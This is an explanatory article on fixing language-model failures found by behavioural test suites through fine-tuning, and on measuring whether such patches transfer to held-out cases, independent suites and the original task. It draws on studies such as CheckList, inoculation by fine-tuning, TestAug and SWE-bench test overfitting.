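# Fine-tuning language models on test-suite failures: whether it fixes the bugs and whether the fix carries over to other suites

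## What a test suite finds and what counts as fixing it

Behavioural testing checks a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to classify or produce text) one ability at a time. A tester runs the model on inputs that require an ability, such as understanding "not", and compares its outputs with what a competent reader would expect. The method comes from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its inner workings. A test suite is a collection of such inputs with the behaviour expected on each. Suites regularly reveal basic failures in models that score well on ordinary benchmarks.

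The usual response to failures on a test suite is to fine-tune the model, which means briefly continuing its training on a small set of examples, here examples of the kind it got wrong. The model then tends to fail the suite's tests much less often. However, it may not have gained the missing ability, and it may not do better on a suite that someone else wrote. Much of the controlled evidence on these two questions dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns BERT and its relatives, which are small models by current standards and mostly sort text into categories. There are also results from 2025 and 2026 on large language models.

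### Testing one ability at a time

The standard method is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) together with a free software tool. One of their examples concerns sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The tester writes a template, a sentence with slots:

I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}.

Each slot gets a word list. In a small example, the first list has "didn't" and "can't say I", the second has "love" and "like", and the third has "food", "flight" and "service". The combinations give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". Each sentence is a test case, and the right answer for all twelve is "negative". If a model gets nine of them wrong, its failure rate is 9/12, or 75%. With longer word lists, Ribeiro and colleagues measured a failure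 rate of 76.4% on Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019.

The number of test cases matters because a model may handle negation correctly in "didn't" but not in "can't say I". In a two-hour study, participants who had CheckList's list of abilities and its templates wrote about 198 cases per test and found an average of 6.2 serious bugs each, compared with about 7 cases per test and 2.2 bugs for participants who had neither.

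A functionality is the narrow behaviour that a group of test cases checks, such as "a negated positive statement is negative". Related functionalities form a functionality class, such as negation. CheckList organises its tests in a grid, by abilities like these and by three types of test.

The negation template above is a minimum functionality test, which uses simple inputs with known right answers, much like a unit test in software. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as "Cuba" for "Canada", and counted a failure when the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Google's service failed 20.8% of these cases. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output one way, or at least not the other. For example,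 adding "You are lame." or a similar insult to a tweet shouldn't raise its sentiment score, but the score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Invariance and directional expectation tests can use unlabeled tweets because they compare a model's outputs before and after a change.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, put all three types into one notation. A test case is a pair (X, b), where X is a list of inputs and b is a function that takes the model's predictions on all of them and returns 1 for expected behaviour and 0 otherwise. For a functionality F, with Ŷ standing for the predictions on a case, the pass rate is

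s(F) = (1/|F|) × Σ b(Ŷ), summed over the cases in F.

Each case in a minimum functionality test has one input, and it passes if the model gives that input the expected label. Each case in an invariance test has an original input and altered versions of it, and it passes only if the model's top label is the same for all of them. So a case with ten altered names is harder to pass than a case with two, and failure rates from different types of test aren't directly comparable.

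A model can have high ordinary accuracy and still fail many of a suite's tests. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and its retrained variant, RoBERTa, after fine-tuning both on film reviews. On review sentences containing a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. But when neutral words separated the negation from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of cases and RoBERTa 30.2%.

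A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The commercial services in the same study passed a simple fairness check by always rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services weren't unfair enough to fail that check.

### What a patch is, and where to measure it

Here, a patch is a change to a trained model meant to correct a failure found in testing, usually by fine-tuning on cases that show the failure. For the negation example, a developer would fill the template a few hundred times, label every sentence "negative", and train the model on the result. *HateCheck* (2021), which introduced a test suite for hate speech detectors, proposed that users add training cases resembling the tests their model did badly on, but warned of unforeseen biases. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the passage.

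The negation patch shows where such a bias could come from. Every training sentence contains a negation and is labeled "negative". A model can fit that data perfectly with the rule "a negation means a bad review", without relating the negation to the word it negates. A rule that gives the right answers on the training cases without the intended ability is called a shortcut. This one gets "I didn't love the food" right but "The food is not poor" wrong. A model that classified the second sentence correctly before the patch may now get it wrong, which is called a regression.

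"Fixed" therefore needs a place of measurement. There are five, ordered here by how closely the data resembles what the patch trained on:

1. The trained cases themselves.
2. New cases of the same functionality, such as negated praise in fresh wording.
3. Other functionalities, beginning with close relatives like negated complaints and moving out to typos or changes of name.
4. Independent suites, whose authors, templates and generator all differ from those behind the training data.
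5. Data from the original task, for instance film reviews that the developer set aside before the model's first training. The score here is the original-task accuracy.

All cases other than the trained ones should be held out, meaning that the developer keeps them out of the patch's training data and uses them only for measurement. Transfer is an improvement on functionalities or suites that were not in that training data.

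Fine-tuning optimizes a model's answers only on the training cases, so its performance on other inputs can get better or worse. Luz de Araujo and Roth further fine-tuned a BERT sentiment model on CheckList's sentiment suite alone. Judging from the combined suite-and-task scores they report, the average pass rate on new cases of the trained functionalities rose from about 61% to almost 100%. Accuracy on film reviews, which the suite doesn't measure, dropped from 91.74% to 82.34%, or 41 more errors on a test set of 436 sentences.

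Improvement on functionalities left out of fine-tuning can be misleading in the same way. Luz de Araujo and Roth found in *Checking HateCheck* (2022) that fine-tuning a hate speech detector on part of the HateCheck suite raised accuracy on held-out functionalities but lowered it on held-out classes and on ordinary hate speech data.

Independent suites matter even for teams that already test a great deal, because a team's own benchmark can miss many bugs. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service had an in-house benchmark for negation and had repeatedly found and fixed bugs. The service still failed 98.4% and 100% of cases in two of CheckList's negation tests, and the team found many previously unknown bugs in a single five-hour session. There is no record of how the team made its earlier fixes, so these results are not evidence about fine-tuning in particular.

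### Why a random split leaves near-copies on both sides

Shuffling the filled templates and setting some aside is the obvious way to get held-out cases, but it tests very little when the data is made from templates. If a model trains on nine of the twelve negation sentences, every word in the remaining three also occurs in the training sentences, in the same position, no matter which three are held out. A model trained on "I didn't love the food" and "I didn't like the flight" needs to generalize very little to handle "I didn't love the flight".

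Linjordet and Balog (2020), in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, measured the size of the effect on a different task, translating English questions into a database query language. They generated their questions from templates. For example, "Is {B} in the {A} industry?" yields both "Is robot comics in the publishing industry?" and "Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry?". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct output on a scale from 0 to 100. One of their trained models scored 85.08 on held-out questions whose templates also occurred in training, and 54.39 on questions from templates that didn't.

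In a more extreme case, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues built a deliberately limited system for *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018). It picks a query template from its training data and fills in the slots, so it cannot produce a new kind of query. On questions about university courses, it scored 80% under the usual split, but 0% when no query template appeared in both the training and test data.

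Models can still learn something beyond their templates. Two of Linjordet and Balog's three systems improved on unseen templates as the training data grew. But a random split can't separate that kind of learning from memory of the templates. At a minimum, the data should be split by template, so that all the fillings of one sentence frame land on the same side. This only partly solves the problem, because templates by one author can still share wording, and particular words can still go with particular labels throughout the suite.

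### The same problem in program repair

Researchers met this problem earlier in automated program repair, where a tool searches for a patch, or change to the source code, that makes a program pass its tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 buggy student versions of six small C programs. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that a tool generated to exercise every branch of a model solution. When two repair tools were given the instructor's tests, the median patch that passed every test used in its construction passed only 75% of the other suite. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break behaviour as to fix it. The students' own corrections also overfitted. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues found the same pattern in *Investigating Test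 Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), where language models repaired large Python projects. Of the patches that passed tests generated by the same model, 21.8% failed the hidden tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% for GPT-4o. Letting the models revise their code against the visible tests raised those shares to 25.5% and 35.9%. The gap persists with stronger coding agents. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote tougher tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such repair tasks, and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. These experiments search for a code patch instead of fine-tuning a model, but the same rule applies to both. As Wu, Feng and colleagues state it in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), once a test has influenced the patch, it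 cannot count as unseen evidence about it.

### Recording the results

A table with one row per patch and one column per test set shows the five measurements separately. It also needs a row for the unpatched model, because a 50% pass rate after a patch means little without the pass rate before it.

In an invented example, a developer has a sentiment model that is right on 92.0% of 1,000 held-out film reviews but passes only 24% of 400 negated-praise sentences from one template. Patch A fine-tunes the model on those 400 sentences. Patch B adds 400 negated complaints ("The food is not poor") with the correct labels. The developer's suite also has a second negated-praise template, which neither patch trains on, and some tests of typos and names that contain no negations. Another group's suite has 200 negation sentences, half negated praise and half negated complaints.

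| Model | The 400 negated-praise sentences | New template, same functionality | Other functionalities in own suite | Independent suite | Original-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 24 | 27 | 94 | 52 | 92.0 |
| Patch A | 100 | 98 | 94 | 50 | 91.0 |
| Patch B | 99 | 97 | 94 | 88 | 91.7 |

On the developer's own suite, Patch A looks finished. Even the new template gives no warning, because a model that treats every negation as a complaint passes that too. The independent suite is where it fails, and the size of the failure is easy to miss, since 52 and 50 look like no change. Suppose the unpatched model passed 24 of the 100 negated-praise sentences and 80 of the 100 negated complaints. With Patch A it passes 96 and 4. The patch has swapped one failure for another of about the same size, and only a breakdown by functionality reveals it. (A developer who patches repeatedly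 can go on to count the topics that each round fixes and breaks.)

A patch can also score low on somebody else's suite because the tests are faulty. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) because their tests demand more than the task description does, so they can reject correct fixes. Suites for language abilities may well contain similar mistakes, so it is worth reading a sample of the failures before blaming the model.

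The one-point drop in original-task accuracy is a net loss of ten reviews out of 1,000. Whether the drop is real depends on how many reviews changed in each direction. If 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 60 went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the net loss is the same but could easily be noise.

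## Checking that the failures are real and that training can fix them

Some failures that a suite reports are correct answers to badly made test cases, and fine-tuning on these teaches the model to make mistakes. Other failures are real, but more training barely helps. A developer can check for both problems before building a patch.

### How wrong labels pile up among the failures

Suppose a suite has 1,000 cases with two possible answers each, and 2% of the labels are wrong. A model that answers 95% of cases correctly gets 49 of the 980 correctly labeled cases wrong. It also answers 19 of the 20 mislabeled cases correctly, but those 19 count as failures because the answers don't match the labels. The developer therefore collects 68 failures, and training on 19 of them (28%) would teach the model wrong answers.

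If e is the share of wrong labels and a is the model's true accuracy, the share of false failures in a two-way task is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The share of reported failures that come from wrong labels grows as the model gets more accurate, because real failures become rarer while the wrong labels remain. If 2% of labels are wrong, the share is about 8% for a model with 80% accuracy and 67% for one with 99%. These figures assume that the model is equally accurate on mislabeled and correctly labeled cases.

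Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *The Missing Primitive*, which used 182 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions. They started from a version that other researchers had already checked, but their own reviewers still found 15 wrong official answers. After these were corrected, 11 of the 71 failures (15%) by GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, turned out to be correct answers, which left 60 failures.

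In suites built from templates, one labeling mistake can affect every case a template generates. CheckList's suite for detecting duplicate questions has a functionality on asymmetric relations, with pairs like "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?". These are different questions, but the suite labeled such pairs as duplicates. Luz de Araujo and Roth mention in a footnote that they reversed the label before running their experiments because the original seemed unintended. Under the original label, a model that understood the questions would have failed the whole functionality. Fine-tuning on those failures would have taught it to ignore who is faithful to whom, and the fix would have looked perfect on held-out cases from the same template. This kind of error is easy to find, because reading one case is enough to reveal it.

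### Generated cases that change the right answer

Many tools make test cases by altering existing sentences and keeping the old labels, on the assumption that the alteration preserves the meaning. One tool changed "frustrating" to "sparkling" in "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" but kept the label "negative".

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often this happens. They used four generation methods, including CheckList's, to test BERT-based models on five datasets. Of 8,000 generated cases, 3,262 were reported as failures. They sampled 500 of these failures and asked three people to judge each one. The label was wrong in 44% of the sample. The altered text changed the original meaning in 71% and read unnaturally in 57%, and only 15% had neither problem. A change of meaning doesn't always make the label wrong, since a film review is just as positive if the reviewer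 saw the film at the cinema instead of at home. The 44% is a rate among failures, and the rate among all 8,000 cases may well be lower, for the reason in the worked example, but a developer would train on the failures.

Huang and colleagues also built an automatic filter that uses a language model to compare the words around each change before and after it was made, and to estimate how natural the new sentence is. The filter cut the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%, which is still high enough that people need to read the cases.

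They then fine-tuned BERT on film reviews together with generated cases that the model had misclassified. Adding a few randomly chosen cases improved both accuracy and resistance to adversarial attacks, but both fell quickly as the added cases grew towards 25% of the training set. Models trained on the filter's highest-ranked cases did better at every size.

A test case can also have the right label and still not test the intended ability. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) includes a multiple-choice suite that asks which definition fits a word in a given sentence. On an early version, a control model that saw only the answer choices, without the question, scored suspiciously well. One cause was that some wrong choices came from dictionary entries without example sentences, and removing those choices improved the suite. This kind of control is easy to run on any suite whose inputs have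 two parts. If the control scores well, a patched model could also score well without having the intended ability.

### Testing whether a little training helps

When the labels are right, a failure may come from a gap in the model's training data, which a few examples could fill. It may also come from something that the model can't easily learn. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They give the model a small dose of a challenge set, which is a suite on which it does much worse than on its ordinary test data. The procedure has four steps:

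1. Train the model on the original task, then measure it on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
2. Set aside up to 1,000 challenge cases for training and keep separate ones for testing.
3. Continue training the model on doses of different sizes. Stop each run when accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five passes through the training cases.
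4. Measure both test sets again.

If the gap closes and the original score holds, the original training data probably lacked variety, and the model was able to learn the behaviour. If neither score moves, Liu and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect a fundamental weakness of the model. If the original score falls, the challenge cases conflict with the original data. For example, the two sets may have different proportions of each label, or one may contain a shortcut that doesn't work in the other.

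They applied the method to five "stress tests" for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They also applied it to Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test in which a misleading sentence follows each passage. The models were neural networks from before BERT. The table gives the results for one model per task, and a second model showed similar trends.

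| Challenge | What is different about the cases | Performance gap after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 cases | Held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 cases | Held |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Mostly still there | Held |
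| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Mostly still there | Held |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentence pairs about quantities | Closed with 100 cases | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Over 60% closed with 400 cases | Fell by 7% |

The spelling result is the better evidence of a weakness in the model, because even a version that read words character by character didn't adapt. The length test barely challenged this model, whose gap was only 2.5% at the start. The models saw at most 1,000 cases, so neither result proves that they could never learn the behaviour. Scattered wrong labels could also keep a score from rising, which is another reason to check the labels first.

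A closed gap can be misleading too. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't need to. Three rules are enough for most of the numerical cases:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the second sentence contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
- Otherwise, answer "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first.

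These rules get 6,233 of 7,596 cases right (82%) without comparing any numbers. On Adversarial SQuAD, the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage.

The two apparent successes, word overlap and negation, deserve some of the same suspicion. Every negation case ends in the same five words, so a model can close the performance gap by learning to ignore them, without understanding "not" any better elsewhere. Testing on the held-out cases can't detect this because they have the same ending. Liu and colleagues' narrower conclusion that the model could easily recover from this particular challenge still stands.

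The method also needs a reasonable balance of labels. Liu and colleagues excluded another stress test, on antonyms, because all of its cases are labeled "contradiction". A model could pass it by always giving that answer, but its score on the original data would then fall sharply. Collected failures often have this problem. For example, the negated-praise sentences in the earlier sentiment example are all "negative", so a developer would have to add negated sentences with other labels to make the test informative.

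### Later results on science questions, tables and reading

Later studies repeated the test on pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa, with mixed results. *What Does My QA Model Know?* took models trained to answer science exam questions and fine-tuned them on up to 3,000 cases per suite. The models learned most of the suites quickly, and their accuracy on the original task changed little. The paper calls this change in accuracy the "inoculation cost".

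The paper treats such fast learning as evidence that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to get used to the questions. That would be encouraging for fixing failures by fine-tuning, provided that the suite has no shortcut the model could learn just as quickly.

How a study chooses its training settings also affects the diagnosis. For each dose, the science-question study kept the model with the best average of the new and original scores. Liu and colleagues reported the learning rate with the best challenge score. This protects the original task less, so some of the losses they saw may come from their choice of learning rate rather than from a conflict between the datasets.

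Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, got a worse result with RoBERTa. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a Wikipedia information table, contradicts it, or does neither. They altered statements, for example by changing an album's length from 46 to 56 minutes, and fine-tuned the model on 100 of the altered versions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% on test statements where the alteration had reversed the right answer, but fell from 69.6% to 65.7% where the answer had stayed the same. Accuracy on the ordinary test set also fell, from 74.9% to 67.4%, and using 200 or 300 altered statements didn't help.

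Gupta and colleagues suspect that the model relied on shortcuts in the original data that no longer worked in the altered data. The lack of neutral statements in the altered data may also be part of the explanation. Accuracy on the original, non-neutral versions of the altered statements fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, so much of the loss on the full test set probably came from neutral statements.

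A second experiment changed the tables instead of the statements. With 100 training cases, accuracy on altered tables that reversed the answer rose from 44.0% to 50.4%, while the ordinary test score fell to 69.7%. This time the model also got worse on original statements that weren't neutral, so the missing label can't fully explain the drop. Wrong labels may have contributed, since the training labels were 88% accurate in a cross-check.

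For Adversarial SQuAD, *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) tested whether the model was learning to ignore the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu fine-tuned ELECTRA, a small model, on 700 cases, then tested it on a version with each passage's sentences in random order. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

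| Test set | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 71.0 | 81.3 | +10.3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled | 69.1 | 73.9 | +4.9 |
| Original SQuAD | 86.3 | 84.2 | −2.1 |
| TriviaQA, a different question set | 49.8 | 48.0 | −1.8 |

The gain on shuffled passages was less than half as large, which suggests that much of the improvement depended on the misleading sentence's position. Chen and Tanrikulu also trained on the 500 cases where the model's answers had varied most during a trial training run. This raised the shuffled score further, to 76.0, but lowered the TriviaQA score to 46.9. They don't report keeping the training and test cases separate, so the gains on both adversarial sets may be too high. The shuffling is still worth copying, because a developer who can guess the shortcut can often easily make a version of the suite that breaks it.

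### Sorting individual failures by cause

Inoculation gives one diagnosis for a whole suite, although its failures may have different causes. Xing and colleagues sorted failures one problem at a time, using much more recent models. For each of their 182 mathematics problems, they identified a "primitive", the key idea that makes the problem solvable, such as that some quantity stays constant through every allowed step. GPT-5.4 drafted the primitives from the reference solutions, and three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed them.

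Each model first tried to solve the problem normally. The combined results of two further tests then sorted its failures into four categories. In the Discovery test, the model saw only the problem and had to state the key idea, and GPT-5.4 graded its answer against the reference. On a sample of 200 answers, the grades agreed with human judgment 95.5% of the time. In the Execution test, the model received the key idea and had to solve the problem.

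The repair rates come from three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, that together had 341 failures. Xing and colleagues trained the models on 709 other problems, from PhD qualifying exams, so the rates measure transfer rather than the effect of training on the failures themselves.

| Category | States the key idea unaided | Solves the problem when given the idea | Failures | Repaired after training |
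|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery-limited | No | Yes | 147 | 20–24% |
| Capability-limited | No | No | 147 | 7–10% |
| Execution-limited | Yes | No | 27 | 0–19% |
| Utilization-limited | Yes | Yes | 20 | 30–45% |

The ranges cover three training methods. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on written proofs. In the second, the model wrote its own solutions, and a copy of it that could see the proof guided each step. The third, ABSORB, is Xing and colleagues' method. It gives the copy only the key idea and limits how strongly the copy can push the model away from its own choices. ABSORB had the highest repair rate in every category. All three methods repaired discovery-limited failures at least twice as often as capability-limited ones.

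The comparison has no baseline for how many failures the untrained models would have "repaired" on a second attempt. Answers to hard problems can vary from run to run, and a model that can solve a problem with a hint probably sometimes solves it without one. Some of the difference between the categories may therefore be luck. The figures for the two smallest categories are also rough, since 35% of 20 failures is only seven problems.

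Fine-tuning can also cause more regressions than repairs. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on the 182 problems from 38.5% to 32.4%, while ABSORB raised it to 44.0%.

The causes of failure vary with the model's strength. For the weakest model tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 68% of failures were capability-limited. For GPT-5.4 (March 2026), only 10% were capability-limited and 53% were utilization-limited, meaning the model could state the key idea and could use it, but did not do both when solving the problem. Some of those failures may be fixable without training, since GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 74.2% when it worked from its own statement of the key idea. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of the largest Qwen3.5 model from 47.8% to 36.8%, probably because the ideas it stated were usually wrong.

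### Whether to correct the test, patch or change the model

Correcting the test comes first, because wrong labels distort every later measurement. Reading a small sample of the failures is enough to find out whether there is a problem. If 28% of the failures are false, a random sample of ten has a 96% chance of containing at least one. After finding a false failure, the developer should check the template or alteration that produced it, correct or delete all the affected cases, and score the model again.

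A patch is worth trying if training on around 100 cases closes most of the gap without lowering accuracy on the original task, or if the model can solve many of the failed cases with a hint. Before building the full patch, the developer should test the lightly trained model on cases where the most likely shortcut fails. The developer can make these by, for example, moving the misleading sentence or rewording a phrase that appears in every case.

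If accuracy on the original task falls, the developer can first check whether the training cases have no examples of one label or share a phrase that gives the answer away. The developer can then fix the cases and repeat the small test. If accuracy is still lower, training on more of the same cases is unlikely to restore it.

If the labels are right, and neither score moves, and hints don't help, a more capable model is usually the better choice. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Qwen3.5 model solved 26.4% of the problems, and the best training method raised that to 31.3%. The largest model solved 47.8% with no extra training.

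## Where the training cases come from

Once a developer knows that a failure is real and worth patching, they need training cases that show it. The suite's own failures are seldom enough, because some must be held out for evaluation. More cases can come from handwritten templates, a language model, people paid to find inputs that the model gets wrong, or logs of real use. These sources differ in price, variety and label accuracy.

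### Templates and reworked text

A template produces many cases with little effort, but writing new templates is slow. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AutoTestForge* that an annotator needs about an hour to write five to seven templates, covering only one or two abilities. The labels are usually right, but the cases can be very alike. In one of CheckList's tests for duplicate questions, only the names change from case to case, as in "If Julie and Roy were alone, do you think he would reject her?"

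Reworking text that people have already written and labeled can add more variety. *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes ALiCT, a tool that searches labeled datasets for sentences that fit a functionality, combines or alters them by rule, and inserts words that BERT suggests. Its sentiment cases cover about 3,284 distinct grammar rules, compared with 123 for CheckList's.

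The labels are worse, though. People agreed with ALiCT's label on 86% of sampled sentiment cases and 81% of sampled hate speech cases. One review in the source data, "The movie is so thoughtlessly assembled", had the label "positive". By the earlier formula for false failures, if 14% of labels are wrong and a model is right 90% of the time, about 59% of its reported failures are correct answers. Some of the disagreements were mistakes by the people checking the labels, so the real share is probably lower.

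Neither method finds kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to help people find them. LLaMA 2, with 7 billion parameters, wrote 100,000 sentences per task, and the researchers compared its predictions with those of a smaller classifier. People then searched the 10,000 sentences with the largest disagreements for patterns, which they turned into templates. One of the 12 patterns for sentiment was a change of mind, as in "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A RoBERTa classifier with 92.4% accuracy on film reviews classified only 10.17% of the sentences with this pattern correctly.

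### TestAug: sentences from GPT-3

Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *TestAug*, kept the functionalities of existing suites and used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to vary the wording. Their method runs once from fixed examples, unlike AdaTest, a tool in which a person and a language model search for failures together over several rounds. It has four steps:

1. Take the description of a test, such as "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word", and three seed cases from the existing suite, such as "No one admires the seat."
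2. Give these to GPT-3, which continues the list with new sentences, such as "No one appreciates that air traffic controller."
3. Remove invalid cases. Two of the researchers judged 30 to 50 outputs per test. If at least 90% were valid (80% for natural language inference), they accepted GPT-3's output as it was. For sentiment and duplicate questions, they otherwise labeled more outputs until they had at least 100 valid and 100 invalid ones, and trained a RoBERTa classifier to filter the rest.
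4. Turn the new sentences into templates. If a noun, verb or adjective from a seed reappears in a new sentence, it becomes a slot. "This is not an easy service to appreciate" becomes "This is not an easy {AIR NOUN} to appreciate", where the slot takes words such as "seat" and "pilot".

For sentiment, 292 seed sentences led to 3,275 new ones, and 29 templates led to 1,441 new ones. Yang and colleagues put the saving in manual effort at 98% or more, but that figure is the share of templates that came from the expansion step (1,441 of 1,470) and leaves out the labeling. Fifteen tests needed a filter, and at 200 labeled sentences each, that makes at least 3,000 judgments. That is still less work than writing 1,441 templates by hand, which would take more than 200 hours at the rate Xing, Ma and colleagues estimate.

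GPT-3's error rate depended heavily on the test. Every output was valid for one test about a person's current and previous jobs, but only 47% were valid for a test that swaps active and passive sentences. The filters were right on 87% to 98% of cases, so some invalid cases remained. Xing, Ma and colleagues later reused TestAug's cases, found inconsistent labels, and had to filter the cases again.

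### The patched failure rate

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether the new suite finds more bugs than the old one. They couldn't tell from a model's failure rates on the two suites, because a large suite with a low failure rate may contain more failures than a small suite with a high one. They therefore compared how well each suite works as fine-tuning data for fixing bugs.

They pooled the two suites and drew a random sample of the pool as the test set, T. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the remaining CheckList-style cases and another copy on the remaining TestAug cases. Then they measured both copies on T:

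patched failure rate = (1/|T|) × Σ 1(M(x) ≠ y), summed over the cases in T,

where M(x) is the patched model's answer to case x, y is the right answer, and 1(…) counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A lower rate means that training on the suite repaired more of the pool. The table gives the rates in percent, with standard deviations over five random splits. ALBERT and DistilBERT are small variants of BERT. The last two columns come from patches that used only part of the TestAug data, and Yang and colleagues didn't build the template expansion for inference.

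| Task and model | Unpatched | CheckList-style data | All TestAug data | GPT-3's sentences only | Expanded templates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, ALBERT | 32.6 ± 5.7 | 13.4 ± 6.5 | 11.3 ± 10.0 | 9.6 ± 8.2 | 10.6 ± 6.6 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 33.9 ± 6.1 | 9.0 ± 4.2 | 8.3 ± 4.2 | 9.9 ± 4.9 | 8.5 ± 1.6 |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 29.5 ± 10.9 | 6.5 ± 3.4 | 3.9 ± 2.1 | 5.1 ± 3.3 | 4.9 ± 2.1 |
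| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 14.2 ± 6.1 | 3.7 ± 2.3 | 1.6 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 2.7 ± 2.7 |
| Paraphrase, ALBERT | 38.1 ± 3.8 | 7.1 ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 5.8 ± 1.8 |
| Paraphrase, BERT | 36.0 ± 4.9 | 6.2 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 5.6 ± 1.1 |
| Paraphrase, DistilBERT | 49.8 ± 10.2 | 12.5 ± 16.4 | 1.1 ± 2.4 | 7.3 ± 15.8 | 6.4 ± 3.9 |
| Inference, ALBERT | 42.8 ± 1.9 | 30.1 ± 4.2 | 23.0 ± 1.6 | – | – |
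| Inference, DistilBERT | 34.7 ± 3.6 | 23.6 ± 6.1 | 16.5 ± 3.9 | – | – |
| Inference, RoBERTa-large | 17.8 ± 4.0 | 8.3 ± 3.1 | 8.0 ± 3.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on either CheckList or TestAug data removed many failures, and TestAug data gave the lower average failure rate for all ten models. Its advantage varied a lot. On paraphrase detection (the duplicate-question task), ALBERT's failure rate fell from 38.1% to 7.1% with CheckList data and to 0.6% with TestAug data, a gap far larger than the spread between splits. For RoBERTa-large on inference, the two datasets worked about equally well.

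The sentiment differences are all smaller than the spread of the CheckList results. Both patches used the same splits, so the difference between them may vary less than the separate spreads suggest, but Yang and colleagues don't report how much it varies. A single bad run can also skew a result. For example, four runs near zero and one near 35% would give DistilBERT's 7.3 ± 15.8.

In paraphrase detection, most of the improvement came from the sentences GPT-3 wrote itself. ALBERT and BERT failed 0.4% of cases when fine-tuned on those sentences alone, while fine-tuning on the expanded templates alone left almost as many failures as fine-tuning on the CheckList data. Leaving out the expanded templates improved the result in four of the seven comparisons.

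TestAug data was also worse than CheckList data for some functionality classes. ALBERT had more failures on sentiment that changes over time when trained on TestAug data, and BERT had more on word choice in paraphrases. RoBERTa-large did worse on syntax and on presupposition, such as inferring from "Florence's brother is intolerant" that Florence has a brother.

### What a pooled test set can hide

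The patched failure rate depends on how much of the pool each suite supplies. Suppose that one patch trains on suite A and another on suite B, and that each does best on new cases from its own suite:

| Patch data | Failures on suite A | Failures on suite B | Pool with 80% from A | Pool with 80% from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Suite B | 12% | 2% | 10.0% | 4.0% |

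The two patches rank differently in the two pools, even though the patches themselves are the same. With these numbers, suite B's patch looks better whenever suite B supplies more than about 56% of the pool. Splitting the cases randomly makes this worse, because it puts near-copies of a suite's training cases into that suite's share of the test set.

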